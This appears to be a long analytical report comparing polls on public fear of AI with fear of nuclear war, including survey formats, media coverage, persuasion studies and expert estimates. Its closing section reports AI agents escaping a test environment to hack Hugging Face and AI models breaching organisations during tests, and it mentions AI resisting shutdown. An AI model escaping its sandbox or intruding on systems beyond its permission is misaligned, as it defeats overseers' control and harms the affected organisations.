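Majorities rated every prediction likely, including some that are hard to reconcile. At least 24% of the sample must have called it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Respondents also had no "not sure" option for these predictions. When the same poll asked whether AI would have a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on humanity, 13% said they weren't sure, and without that option such respondents probably chose "somewhat likely".

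Only 47% answered "mostly negative" to the question about AI's overall effect. At least 6% of the sample must therefore have said that AI would probably destroy humanity without saying that its effect would be mostly negative. Some of them may not have been paying attention. Others may have taken "destroy humanity" to mean making people lazier or less humane, a common complaint about AI, rather than causing extinction.

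The nuclear questions usually gave a period of years, while the Yahoo/YouGov question set no time limit, and many things are likely given unlimited time. Comparing this 53% with the roughly 40% of Americans who called nuclear war likely in 1982 therefore doesn't show that AI had become the greater fear. The 20% who said "very likely" are harder to discount, since people who were merely unsure could have chosen a milder answer.

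## Polls that ask about AI and nuclear war together

The fairest way to compare the two fears is to ask the same people about both. Pollsters in the United States and Britain have done this several times since 2023, and each time more people have pointed to nuclear war than to AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The size of the lead depends heavily on the question. In April 2023, nuclear weapons led AI by 20 points in one American survey, while in another, ten times as many people chose nuclear war as chose AI.

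### The surveys

The 20-point lead comes from the second of YouGov's two polls that month, in which people rated nine possible causes of human extinction one at a time. Rethink Priorities listed five specific causes and asked for the single most likely. YouGov has also let people choose up to three causes from a longer list, in Britain since 2016 and later in the United States. YouGov (2023) gives British results from around the time of the Statement on AI Risk, and YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives American ones. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, gave people no list and asked them to type in three causes.

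Chapman University in California surveys Americans every year about dozens of fears. Its 2026 list covered both war and AI, but the survey does not ask about extinction. KPQ, a radio station in Washington state, lists the top ten fears in *America's Top Fears Just Changed* (2026).

| Survey | Country | People asked | Question | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | US | 1,000 | Concerned that it will end humanity | 66% | 46% |
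| YouGov, April 2023 | US | 1,000 | At least somewhat likely to end humanity | 70% | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | US | 2,444 | Single most likely cause of extinction | 42% | 4% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Britain | – | Up to three most likely causes, from a list | 55% | 17% |
| Elsey and Moss, July–August 2024 | Britain | 1,452 | Three most likely causes in 100 years, no list | 42% | 9% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | US | 1,128 | Up to three most likely causes, from a list | 55% | 16% |
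| Chapman, spring 2026 | US | over 1,200 | Afraid or very afraid | 58% (another world war) | 52% (harm to politics), 50% (harm to the economy) |

Popular Science gives 51.9% for world war in the Chapman survey, but that is the figure for AI harming politics, which the magazine seems to have printed twice. Chapman asked about the United States becoming involved in another world war. In a 2025 YouGov poll of six Western countries, between 68% and 76% of respondents in each expected such a war to be nuclear, according to Global News.

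A study that DW describes also asked the same people about both dangers, but it grouped AI with disinformation, and nuclear war with the collapse of nation states, so it could not measure either one separately.

### How the format changes the gap

The same beliefs can produce different poll results depending on the question. For example, 100 people might all put the chance of extinction this century at 4% from nuclear war, 3% from climate change, 2% from a pandemic and 1% from AI. If a pollster asks them for the single most likely cause, nuclear war gets 100 votes and AI gets none. If they can choose three causes, AI still gets none. But if the pollster asks whether each danger concerns them, and a 1% chance of extinction is enough to concern them, nuclear war and AI both score 100.

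Real respondents disagree with one another, so real results are less extreme, but the same thing happens. Only 8% of Americans chose a pandemic in Rethink Priorities' survey, three years after Covid arrived, while 53% told YouGov they were concerned about a pandemic ending humanity. The 8% therefore doesn't show that few Americans worried about pandemics. The 4% for AI likewise leaves out everyone who fears AI but fears something else even slightly more.

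Rating each danger separately has the opposite weakness, because respondents can say they are concerned about everything. One in ten of YouGov's respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including an alien invasion. Some of them may have been clicking without reading. Without that tenth of the sample, concern would still be higher about nuclear weapons (about 62%) than about AI (about 40%).

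AI also ranked higher for concern than for likelihood in YouGov's poll, coming fifth of the nine causes on the first and seventh on the second. More people were concerned about AI than about asteroids, but asteroids ranked higher for likelihood. The likelihood question had no time limit, and a large asteroid will probably hit Earth eventually. People can believe that without worrying about it, whereas AI was in the news that month. The pattern was stronger for an act of God, which 62% thought at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 42% were concerned about, perhaps because some believers would welcome it.

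Naming a cause also seems to raise concern. Before YouGov mentioned any causes, only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, so at least 23% of the sample expressed concern about nuclear weapons ending humanity but had not expressed concern about extinction in general. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. A more charitable explanation is that some people had not thought much about extinction until the list reminded them of nuclear weapons.

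A poll that lets people choose up to three causes falls between these formats. In one from August 2025, 55% of Americans chose nuclear war and 16% chose AI. The percentages for all the causes add up to about 208, so the average respondent chose about two, and most people who left out AI could have added it without dropping another cause. Zombies got 3% and aliens 2%, which suggests how many people were joking or careless, and AI was well above that level.

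Apart from the single-choice question, AI did worst relative to nuclear war when people had to think of the causes of extinction themselves. Elsey and Moss asked for "three things" likely to lead to extinction within 100 years, used an AI model to sort the answers into categories, and checked the sorting by hand. Only 9% of Britons mentioned AI, compared with the 17% who had picked it from YouGov's list a year earlier, even though about nine in ten of Elsey and Moss's respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have chosen about two each. Climate change rose from 38% to 58%. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that raises awareness of such dangers, had earlier found similar unprompted figures for AI of 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

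Elsey and Moss suggest that people either do not think of AI until somebody mentions it, or think of it but worry about looking silly. The first explanation seems more likely. Naming AI on an anonymous form is not very embarrassing, and by the summer of 2024 the heads of several AI companies had publicly given the same answer. If so, the 9% measures how many people already have AI in mind, and about half of those who would choose it from a list do not.

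Nuclear war also scored lower without a list, at 42% instead of 55%, mainly because the researchers put answers that said only "war" in a separate category. In total, 75% mentioned war or weapons of mass destruction, more than eight times the figure for AI. Many who wrote "war" were presumably thinking of nuclear war, since any other kind seems unlikely to kill everybody.

Poll results can also depend on how the possible causes are grouped. In January 2022, YouGov asked Britons what type of cause was most likely to end humanity, and 51% chose an environmental cause, such as climate change or an asteroid, over a technological one, such as AI or nuclear weapons. But when the same people could choose up to three specific causes, the most common choices were nuclear war (43%) and climate change (42%). AI also overlaps with other causes. Someone who expects an AI system to start a nuclear war,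 or to help a terrorist design a virus, could choose AI, nuclear war or a pandemic.

### Two surges in Britain

YouGov's British series is the longest that covers both AI and nuclear war. The first figures are from YouGov's *Brits agree with Donald Trump* (2016). YouGov (2022) gives the question's wording and a sample size of 1,747 for January 2022.

| | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 38% | 5% |
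| January 2022 | 43% | – |
| Early 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine | 61% | 7% |
| 2023 | 55% | 17% |

Within weeks of the invasion, the share of respondents choosing nuclear war rose by 18 points, while YouGov found the other causes effectively unchanged. The share choosing AI rose by 10 points over fifteen months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and the warnings of spring 2023. No other cause rose in that time. Both fears evidently respond to events, but nuclear war started from a much higher level, and even a year after its peak, more than three times as many people chose it as chose AI.

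Although more Britons named AI as a likely cause of human extinction, the share who thought extinction likely in their own lifetime stayed at around one in ten. The figures on causes don't show how much people fear each one, because someone who thinks humanity will last another 10,000 years can still say what will probably end it. In January 2022, 23% of Britons said that humans would never die out.

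YouGov also asked which dangers the government should make contingency plans for. Support for planning against AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022 and 64% in 2023. In 2023, 88% supported planning against nuclear threats, a gap of 24 points, compared with 38 points on the likely causes of extinction. People can reasonably want a plan for a danger they think unlikely, and they need not have extinction in mind. Asked separately what first came to mind about AI, 17% of Britons gave apocalyptic answers and 52% gave everyday ones, such as its effect on jobs.

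### Who fears which danger

In an April 2023 YouGov poll, young Americans were twice as likely as old ones to be concerned about AI ending humanity, but no more likely to be concerned about nuclear weapons doing so. This doesn't show that each generation fears the technology it grew up with, because young adults were also more concerned about climate change, asteroids, aliens, an act of God and a worldwide inability to have children, and most of these gaps were about as large as the one for AI. Overall, 62% of the young and 29% of the old were concerned about the end of the human race in general.

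Young people's concern about AI therefore needs little special explanation. The exceptions are nuclear weapons and world war, which worried old people as much as young ones. Anyone aged 65 or over in 2023 was at least four during the Cuban missile crisis and at least 25 when ABC broadcast *The Day After*. Those memories may explain why older people remained worried about nuclear weapons but were fairly calm about other threats to humanity, although YouGov did not test this.

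The age difference was still there in August 2025, when 21% of Americans under 30 and 11% of those 65 and over chose AI as a likely cause of extinction. The figures for nuclear war were 61% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Elsey and Moss report only one age difference in their British survey, which gave people no list to choose from, and it is that older people mentioned climate change less often.

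In 2023, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Concern about nuclear weapons was nearly the same in both groups, at 70% among users and 69% among people who never used AI, so careless respondents who claim to use everything and fear everything cannot explain much of the gap. Age is a better explanation. If the heavy users of early 2023 were mostly young, they would have been more worried than average even if they had never used AI.

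By 2026 the relationship seems to have reversed. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, Chapman found that people who used AI a lot worried about it less. Chapman asked about harm to politics, work and relationships rather than extinction, which may account for the difference. As chatbots spread, frequent users may also have come to include more people who found them useful.

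Party differences in these polls may not reflect differences in fear of AI. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, while nearly equal shares chose nuclear war (55% and 56%). Rethink Priorities had found a similar pattern in 2023, when AI was the top choice of about 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats. In Britain, supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to mention AI. Elsey and Moss note that Reform voters seldom named climate change, which left them free to name a less obvious threat. The same could be true of Republicans, since only 12% of them chose climate change in 2025, compared with 56% of Democrats. Asking people to rate AI by itself would show whether the right is more afraid of it.

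### How common fear of nuclear war is now

Nuclear fear has outlasted the Cold War. In a YouGov (2025) poll of 1,148 Americans in late October and early November that year, 46% thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and 37% thought it was not. Although there is no longer a mass movement for a nuclear freeze, the 46% is at least comparable with the early 1980s, when Powell's yearly average peaked at about 40%. The earlier pollsters, however, used different wording and did not recruit online volunteers.

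Other polls on the likelihood of war give similar results. In October 2024, Verasight's *Nuclear war within three years seems unlikely to half of Americans* (2024) found that 32% of 1,000 adults thought a nuclear war likely within three years. That is high for such a short period, since the figure for ten years was only 14 points higher a year later. Unlike the ten-year question, Verasight's did not specify that the United States would be involved, but people may also pay little attention to the number of years a pollster mentions. In YouGov polling reported by Global News, 45% of Americans expected another world war within five to ten years, and the figures across all six countries ranged from 41% to 55%. At the height of the Berlin crisis in 1961, Gallup found that 53% expected a world war within five years.

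Americans' concern about nuclear war has been fairly steady. In autumn 2025, 65% were very or somewhat concerned about personally experiencing one, compared with 69% in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. Only 37% had considered what they would do in a nuclear attack. The share was 42% among people aged 45 and over and 31% among younger adults.

More Democrats (57%) than Republicans (37%) thought a nuclear war likely, and 88% of Democrats had little or no confidence in President Trump to make good decisions about nuclear weapons. As recently as that August, the two parties had been equally likely to see nuclear war as a cause of extinction. People may agree on what would end humanity but disagree about whether the current president will cause it.

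The answer scale can make nuclear fear look larger or smaller, as it does with AI. In February 2026, AP-NORC (2026) found that 52% of Americans were highly concerned about Russia's nuclear programme, while YouGov had found the previous November that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about Russia having nuclear weapons. Including the 29% of AP-NORC's respondents who chose the middle answer brings its total to 81%, close to YouGov's figure. AP-NORC has also asked about North Korea's programme ten times since January 2019, and the share who were highly concerned has stayed between 45% and 54%.

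There is little sign that the Iran war of 2026 raised these figures. YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 Americans in July how they felt about various countries having nuclear weapons, and 82% were concerned about Iran. For countries that YouGov had also asked about the previous autumn, concern had barely changed, going from 84% to 85% for North Korea and from 76% to 72% for Pakistan, and staying at 64% for Israel. These questions are a poor test, however, because someone can be no more concerned about North Korea's weapons than before and still think a nuclear war has become more likely. Repeating the question about the next ten years would be a better test.

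### Has AI overtaken nuclear war?

None of these surveys shows AI ahead of nuclear war as a threat to humanity's survival. However, the most recent one to measure both as causes of extinction is from August 2025, before the alarm over AI in 2026. A Politico poll that September found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), which reports the result, gives no comparable figure for nuclear war.

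Chapman's 2026 survey comes closest to showing more fear of AI than of nuclear war. For the first time, two fears about AI made its top ten, and both ranked above the fear of Iran using nuclear weapons. Popular Science wrongly says this was the first year Chapman asked about AI. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) included AI replacing people in the workforce, which frightened 46.8% of Americans. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), that fear rose to 49.2% and ranked 17th, already slightly above Iran using nuclear weapons at 48.0%.

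The two questions about politics and the economy were new in 2026, so neither could have made Chapman's 2025 top ten, however frightened people were.

| Afraid or very afraid | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% | 61.1% |
| US involvement in another world war | 55.3% | 58.0% |
| AI harming the political process | not asked | 51.9% |
| Loved ones becoming seriously ill | 58.9% | 51.8% |
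| AI hurting the economy | not asked | 49.7% |
| Biological warfare | 52.3% | 48.2% |
| Whatever ranked tenth | 52.7% | 47.3% |

AI also ranked higher because most of the familiar fears fell between 2025 and 2026, some by seven or eight points. Neither of the new AI figures would have made the top ten in 2025. A change in how Chapman carried out the survey may partly explain the declines, since it is hard to think of an event that would make Americans calmer about both corruption and their relatives' health. Fear of a world war rose slightly, but the change is within the survey's margin of error of 3.8 points.

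Fear of AI replacing people at work, the only AI fear that Chapman had measured before, did not become more common. It was still in the top 25 but not in the top ten, so at most 47.3% of respondents reported it, down from 49.2%. Chapman's ranking is good evidence that about half of Americans are afraid of what AI might do to politics and the economy. But a person may fear fake campaign videos more than an Iranian bomb because the videos are already on her phone, and still believe that the bomb would be far worse.

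## How news coverage, films and public figures affect fear of AI

In 2023, for the first time, three leading American newspapers linked the word "apocalypse" with AI more often than with nuclear war. Nuclear war was still far ahead of AI in that year's polls on the expected causes of human extinction, so public fear does not simply follow newspaper coverage. Alarming coverage could still have some effect on fear, which researchers have tried to measure by showing people headlines, articles and campaign messages.

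### Four decades of newspaper apocalypses

A scholar of the apocalypse in the ancient world and a researcher on press coverage searched the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post from 1980 to 2023 for the words "apocalypse" and "apocalyptic", leaving out articles about religion or entertainment. They reported in The Conversation that they found 9,380 articles that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI.

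Nuclear war dominated newspaper coverage of global threats until the end of the Cold War. By the 1990s climate change and disease had overtaken it, and in the 2000s and 2010s the coverage was mostly about the environment. Newspapers then published almost three times as many articles about disease in four years of Covid as in all of the 2010s. AI received almost no coverage until 2015.

The two researchers treat these counts as an indicator of public concern, because earlier work on policy issues found that the media reflect opinion even more than they shape it. For AI and nuclear war, the counts don't match the polls. Reporters write about what is new, and nuclear weapons were not new in 2023. An article that ridicules the idea of an AI apocalypse also counts the same as one that predicts it. The counts may be a better guide to how concern changes over time, since the share of Britons who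 chose AI rose as coverage grew.

James Lewis, a technology analyst at the Washington think tank CSIS, believes that fear of AI grew out of fear of the bomb. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he argues that nuclear war was the only technological danger that ever really threatened humanity's existence, and that it became the template for imaginary ones. Films such as *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove* taught audiences that uncontrolled science puts everyone at risk. The newspaper counts partly fit this account, because journalists kept using the vocabulary of nuclear apocalypse for other dangers after the Cold War. But the shared vocabulary doesn't prove that the older fear caused the newer ones, since people can have separate reasons to fear a new danger.

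### What alarming headlines do

Critics of talk about AI causing human extinction often say that it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim through three online experiments with 10,800 American and British participants, most of them American, between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

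Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. The headlines were about AI's existential risks for one group, its present harms for another and its benefits for the third. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

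The existential headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. When the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, which is proportionally about half as large and could be due to chance.

If such headlines distracted people, they should also have lowered ratings of present harms. The table shows how much they changed them.

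| Rating of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the +0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, although the −0.42 came very close to significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was the largest. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

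These results are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people less concerned about bias or jobs. But participants could rate every danger highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the idea that extinction talk distracts individuals, but leave open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The critics were largely complaining about these institutional effects.

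For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans about AI before and after they read excerpts from three articles. The study ran from January to May 2026. One group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet, which included a passage suggesting that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

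Reading about catastrophe, with nuclear weapons as a comparison, clearly worsened participants' view of AI's effect on society. They answered the same question before and after the reading, and the statistical evidence for a change was very strong. The result on safety testing is weaker because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after, in the same order for everyone, so some of the change could come from the questions. They used the same method for loss of control, and the results were too uncertain to show whether the reading changed participants' expectations that humans would lose control of AI.

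Another 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions described the systems in human terms, such as how they "think", and the others did not. The difference had little effect on people's opinions, so an article's claims about the danger probably matter more than whether it makes AI sound like a person.

Both teams measured opinion right after the reading. After *The Day After* aired in 1983, people thought more about nuclear war for only a few weeks, and the effect of five headlines may well fade sooner. But people normally see such headlines repeatedly, and the effect of that repetition can't be measured in a single session.

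### Which warnings persuade

Campaigners want people to act, which is harder to achieve than changing their answers on a five-point survey scale. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public on AI risks, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They wrote three messages on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

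Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle and did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six.

Trippenbach and colleagues only ranked messages against one another, so their method cannot support their conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public. Someone who found all 18 messages compelling would still have had to call some of them the least compelling. Respondents were also guessing what would move them to act. With only three messages per theme, one bad message could lower a theme's score, as happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality did badly.

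They offer three explanations for the low score, none of which the survey tested: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. The first is hard to reconcile with the huge audience for *The Day After*. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war did not seem remote in 1983, because schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered bombed cities. That makes lack of experience the more plausible explanation, since the film reminded viewers of death at least as much as any message about AI does.

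Focus groups in the summer of 2026 produced similar results. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which American conservatives and liberals registered their reactions to scripts about AI. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

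In the August round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that risks people had dismissed as fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

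That conclusion needs some caution because Engagious doesn't say how many people took part. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. But a story about a real event could well persuade people who distrust billionaires' predictions.

Safety groups have also started paying people who already have an audience. Earlier, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars mainly on persuading elite institutions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A video that it paid another YouTube creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. View counts don't measure whether viewers were convinced,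 however.

### Killer robots and forecasts

Many people who work on AI blame Hollywood for the way the public imagines it. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories came from science fiction and kept people from understanding what the technology could do. One cited the Pinocchio story and gave Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, as its modern version. Another said thought experiments about superintelligence were vivid and easy to talk about, but that this did not make the scenarios they described the greatest risk.

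Trippenbach and colleagues think films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have mixed effects. The films help people imagine losing control of AI, but may also make the idea seem as fictional as superhero villains. This is their argument, not a finding about audiences.

The focus groups give a little evidence that familiarity with killer robots does not stop people from believing in a danger once they can connect it to a real incident. Participants in August brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but they took the danger more seriously than the July groups had. The script had mentioned Hollywood, which probably prompted some of these references. The effect of *The Terminator* is hard to measure directly because most adults have known about its killer robots for decades, so researchers can no longer compare their views before and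 after seeing the film.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes how AI systems could speed up AI research until they far surpass people. It attracted a good deal of media attention. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that it persuaded fewer people than it might have, because readers with a poor sense of exponential growth would find its pace unrealistic, but they give no data on its readers.

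### A book talk and a documentary

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In March 2026 about 180 people came to hear Soares discuss the book at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and then took audience questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after.

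They matched the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe rose from about 50% to about 70%. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could move only by a whole range. The average rose by only six points. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

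Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher estimate and none a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher estimate and two gave a lower one. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have been more inclined to say they had known little.

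The audience was also likely to be interested already, since they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with this title, and 93% agreed with the Statement on AI Risk before Soares began. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to skip the second, the results exaggerate the effect. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and there was no comparison group who heard a different one. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard a speaker argue for high ones. The study shows that some newcomers gave higher estimates at the end of the evening, but nobody was surveyed again weeks later, so it cannot show whether the change lasted. It also cannot show how readers of the book react.

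*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its co-director, Daniel Roher, is about to become a father and wants to know what sort of world his child will live in. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* reports that he interviewed Amodei as well as critics such as the journalist Karen Hao and the linguist Emily Bender. It judges that he made the film for a mainstream audience rather than for people who follow technology.

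The blogger thezvi, who praises the film in *Movie Review*, describes how Roher becomes more frightened as he asks questions, then looks for reasons to be optimistic. According to Tallerico, in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, the film ends in uncertainty and with a call for everyone to talk about AI more. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026) reports that a panel after a screening there in May turned to how society builds and regulates AI, and who benefits, rather than to extinction.

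No published study appears to examine how the film affected its viewers. Researchers could prepare for *The Day After* because much of the country would watch it on one evening. People who buy tickets to a documentary about AI see it on different days, and they have chosen the subject, as the Harvard audience had.

### How p(doom) figures travel

Since 2023 journalists have often asked prominent people for their p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several of the answers.

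| Person | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | around 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% to 20% |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

These figures do not all refer to the same outcome. Axios notes that some people use p(doom) to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Amodei's figure is for a "catastrophic outcome". Two people with the same view about extinction could therefore give quite different numbers.

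A p(doom) also combines the chance that someone builds a dangerous AI with the chance that it then kills people. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is only about the second, so a reader could fully accept the title's claim and still have a p(doom) of 20% if she thought governments would probably stop anyone from building such an AI. Kestin and Soares avoided part of this ambiguity by telling their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", but this assumption probably raised the estimates.

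The figures can also change as people repeat them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99% rather than 99.99%, which raises humanity's implied chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Field also reports LeCun's estimate as effectively zero, whereas in the remark Axios quotes, LeCun only ranks AI below nuclear war.

Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", and LeCun has said something similar. Newspapers can easily print "10% to 20%" without that warning, and a range makes a guess look like a measurement. Such figures may influence what people tell pollsters. Showing the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents examples of very rare events led them to give far lower estimates, so reading that a Nobel laureate says 10% to 20% might lead people to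 give higher ones.

Surveys of many researchers depend less on one person's gut feeling, but the headline figure still depends on the choice of average, as it does in polls of the public. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

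### Are experts calmer than the public?

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 400 registered US voters and about 120 AI experts rated 18 risks, from threats to privacy to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the risks, including the existential ones, as more likely than the experts did. They also rated the risks in general as more damaging and preferred slower AI development. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much worse if they happened.

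Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave open whether the voters were too alarmed or the experts too relaxed. Experts know more about the technology, but many also build it for a living and have reason to play down its dangers. The experts who answered may not be typical, because the researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading conferences and only 120 agreed to take part.

Separate surveys don't show whether the public is more alarmed than researchers. The researchers' median was 5%, while the median among non-experts was 15% in Rethink Priorities' survey and 2% in the Forecasting Research Institute's, and the surveys differed in wording and samples. The 2024 study is better evidence because both groups rated the same risks, but it predates the AI break-ins of 2026, and opinion in either group may have changed since.

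Experts also disagree with one another. In Field's survey of 111 experts, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have held both views, which are compatible because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. The experts fell roughly into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control.

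The least worried respondents were the least familiar with the arguments for worrying. About 63% of the sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual argument for why an AI system would resist shutdown. Field suggests explaining such concepts better. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single safety fellowship, so knowing the arguments may not have caused their worry.

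### Does fear sell AI?

Since the Statement on AI Risk, critics with quite different politics have continued to suspect that executives talk about extinction to advertise their products. Hoes and Gilardi cite an article by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender as a source for the charge that talk of extinction diverts attention from proven harms and benefits technology companies. Lewis, who thinks most rules for AI are unnecessary or harmful, complains that companies and commentators use the public's taste for apocalypse to win attention, in a "self-reinforcing cycle of warnings". In 2023 the editors of Nature called such stories "fearmongering". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

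*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction attracts investment and distracts people from present harms. Investment in AI and talk of extinction did grow together, but ChatGPT could have caused both, by attracting investors and by making people worry about where the technology was heading. Even if the talk did bring in money, that would not show that it distracted anyone from present harms. Companies have plenty of reason to worry about those harms, which can damage their brands.

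The other common reply is that many of the people giving the warnings, like Hinton and Bengio in 2023, have no AI to sell. A more recent example is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Such people can have other motives, including book sales, donations or attention, but they are unlikely to be trying to raise the value of an AI company.

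Frightening talk about AI seems to be poor advertising to the public. Hou and colleagues found that their "Doomsday" packet made readers less favourable to AI. The voters whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed saw more danger in AI than the experts did, and were also keener to slow it down. Neither study asked investors, who may react differently to the same warnings.

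## July to December 2026: AI agents' break-ins and public alarm

By the autumn of 2026, people who warned that humanity might lose control of AI had several real cases to cite. In July, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped a controlled test at OpenAI and hacked into Hugging Face. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These break-ins did far less harm than the bombing of Hiroshima, but they made it easier to believe that an AI system might do things its makers had not allowed.

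### The September warnings

Early in September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working to keep AI systems under human control, publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling an AI far more capable than people.

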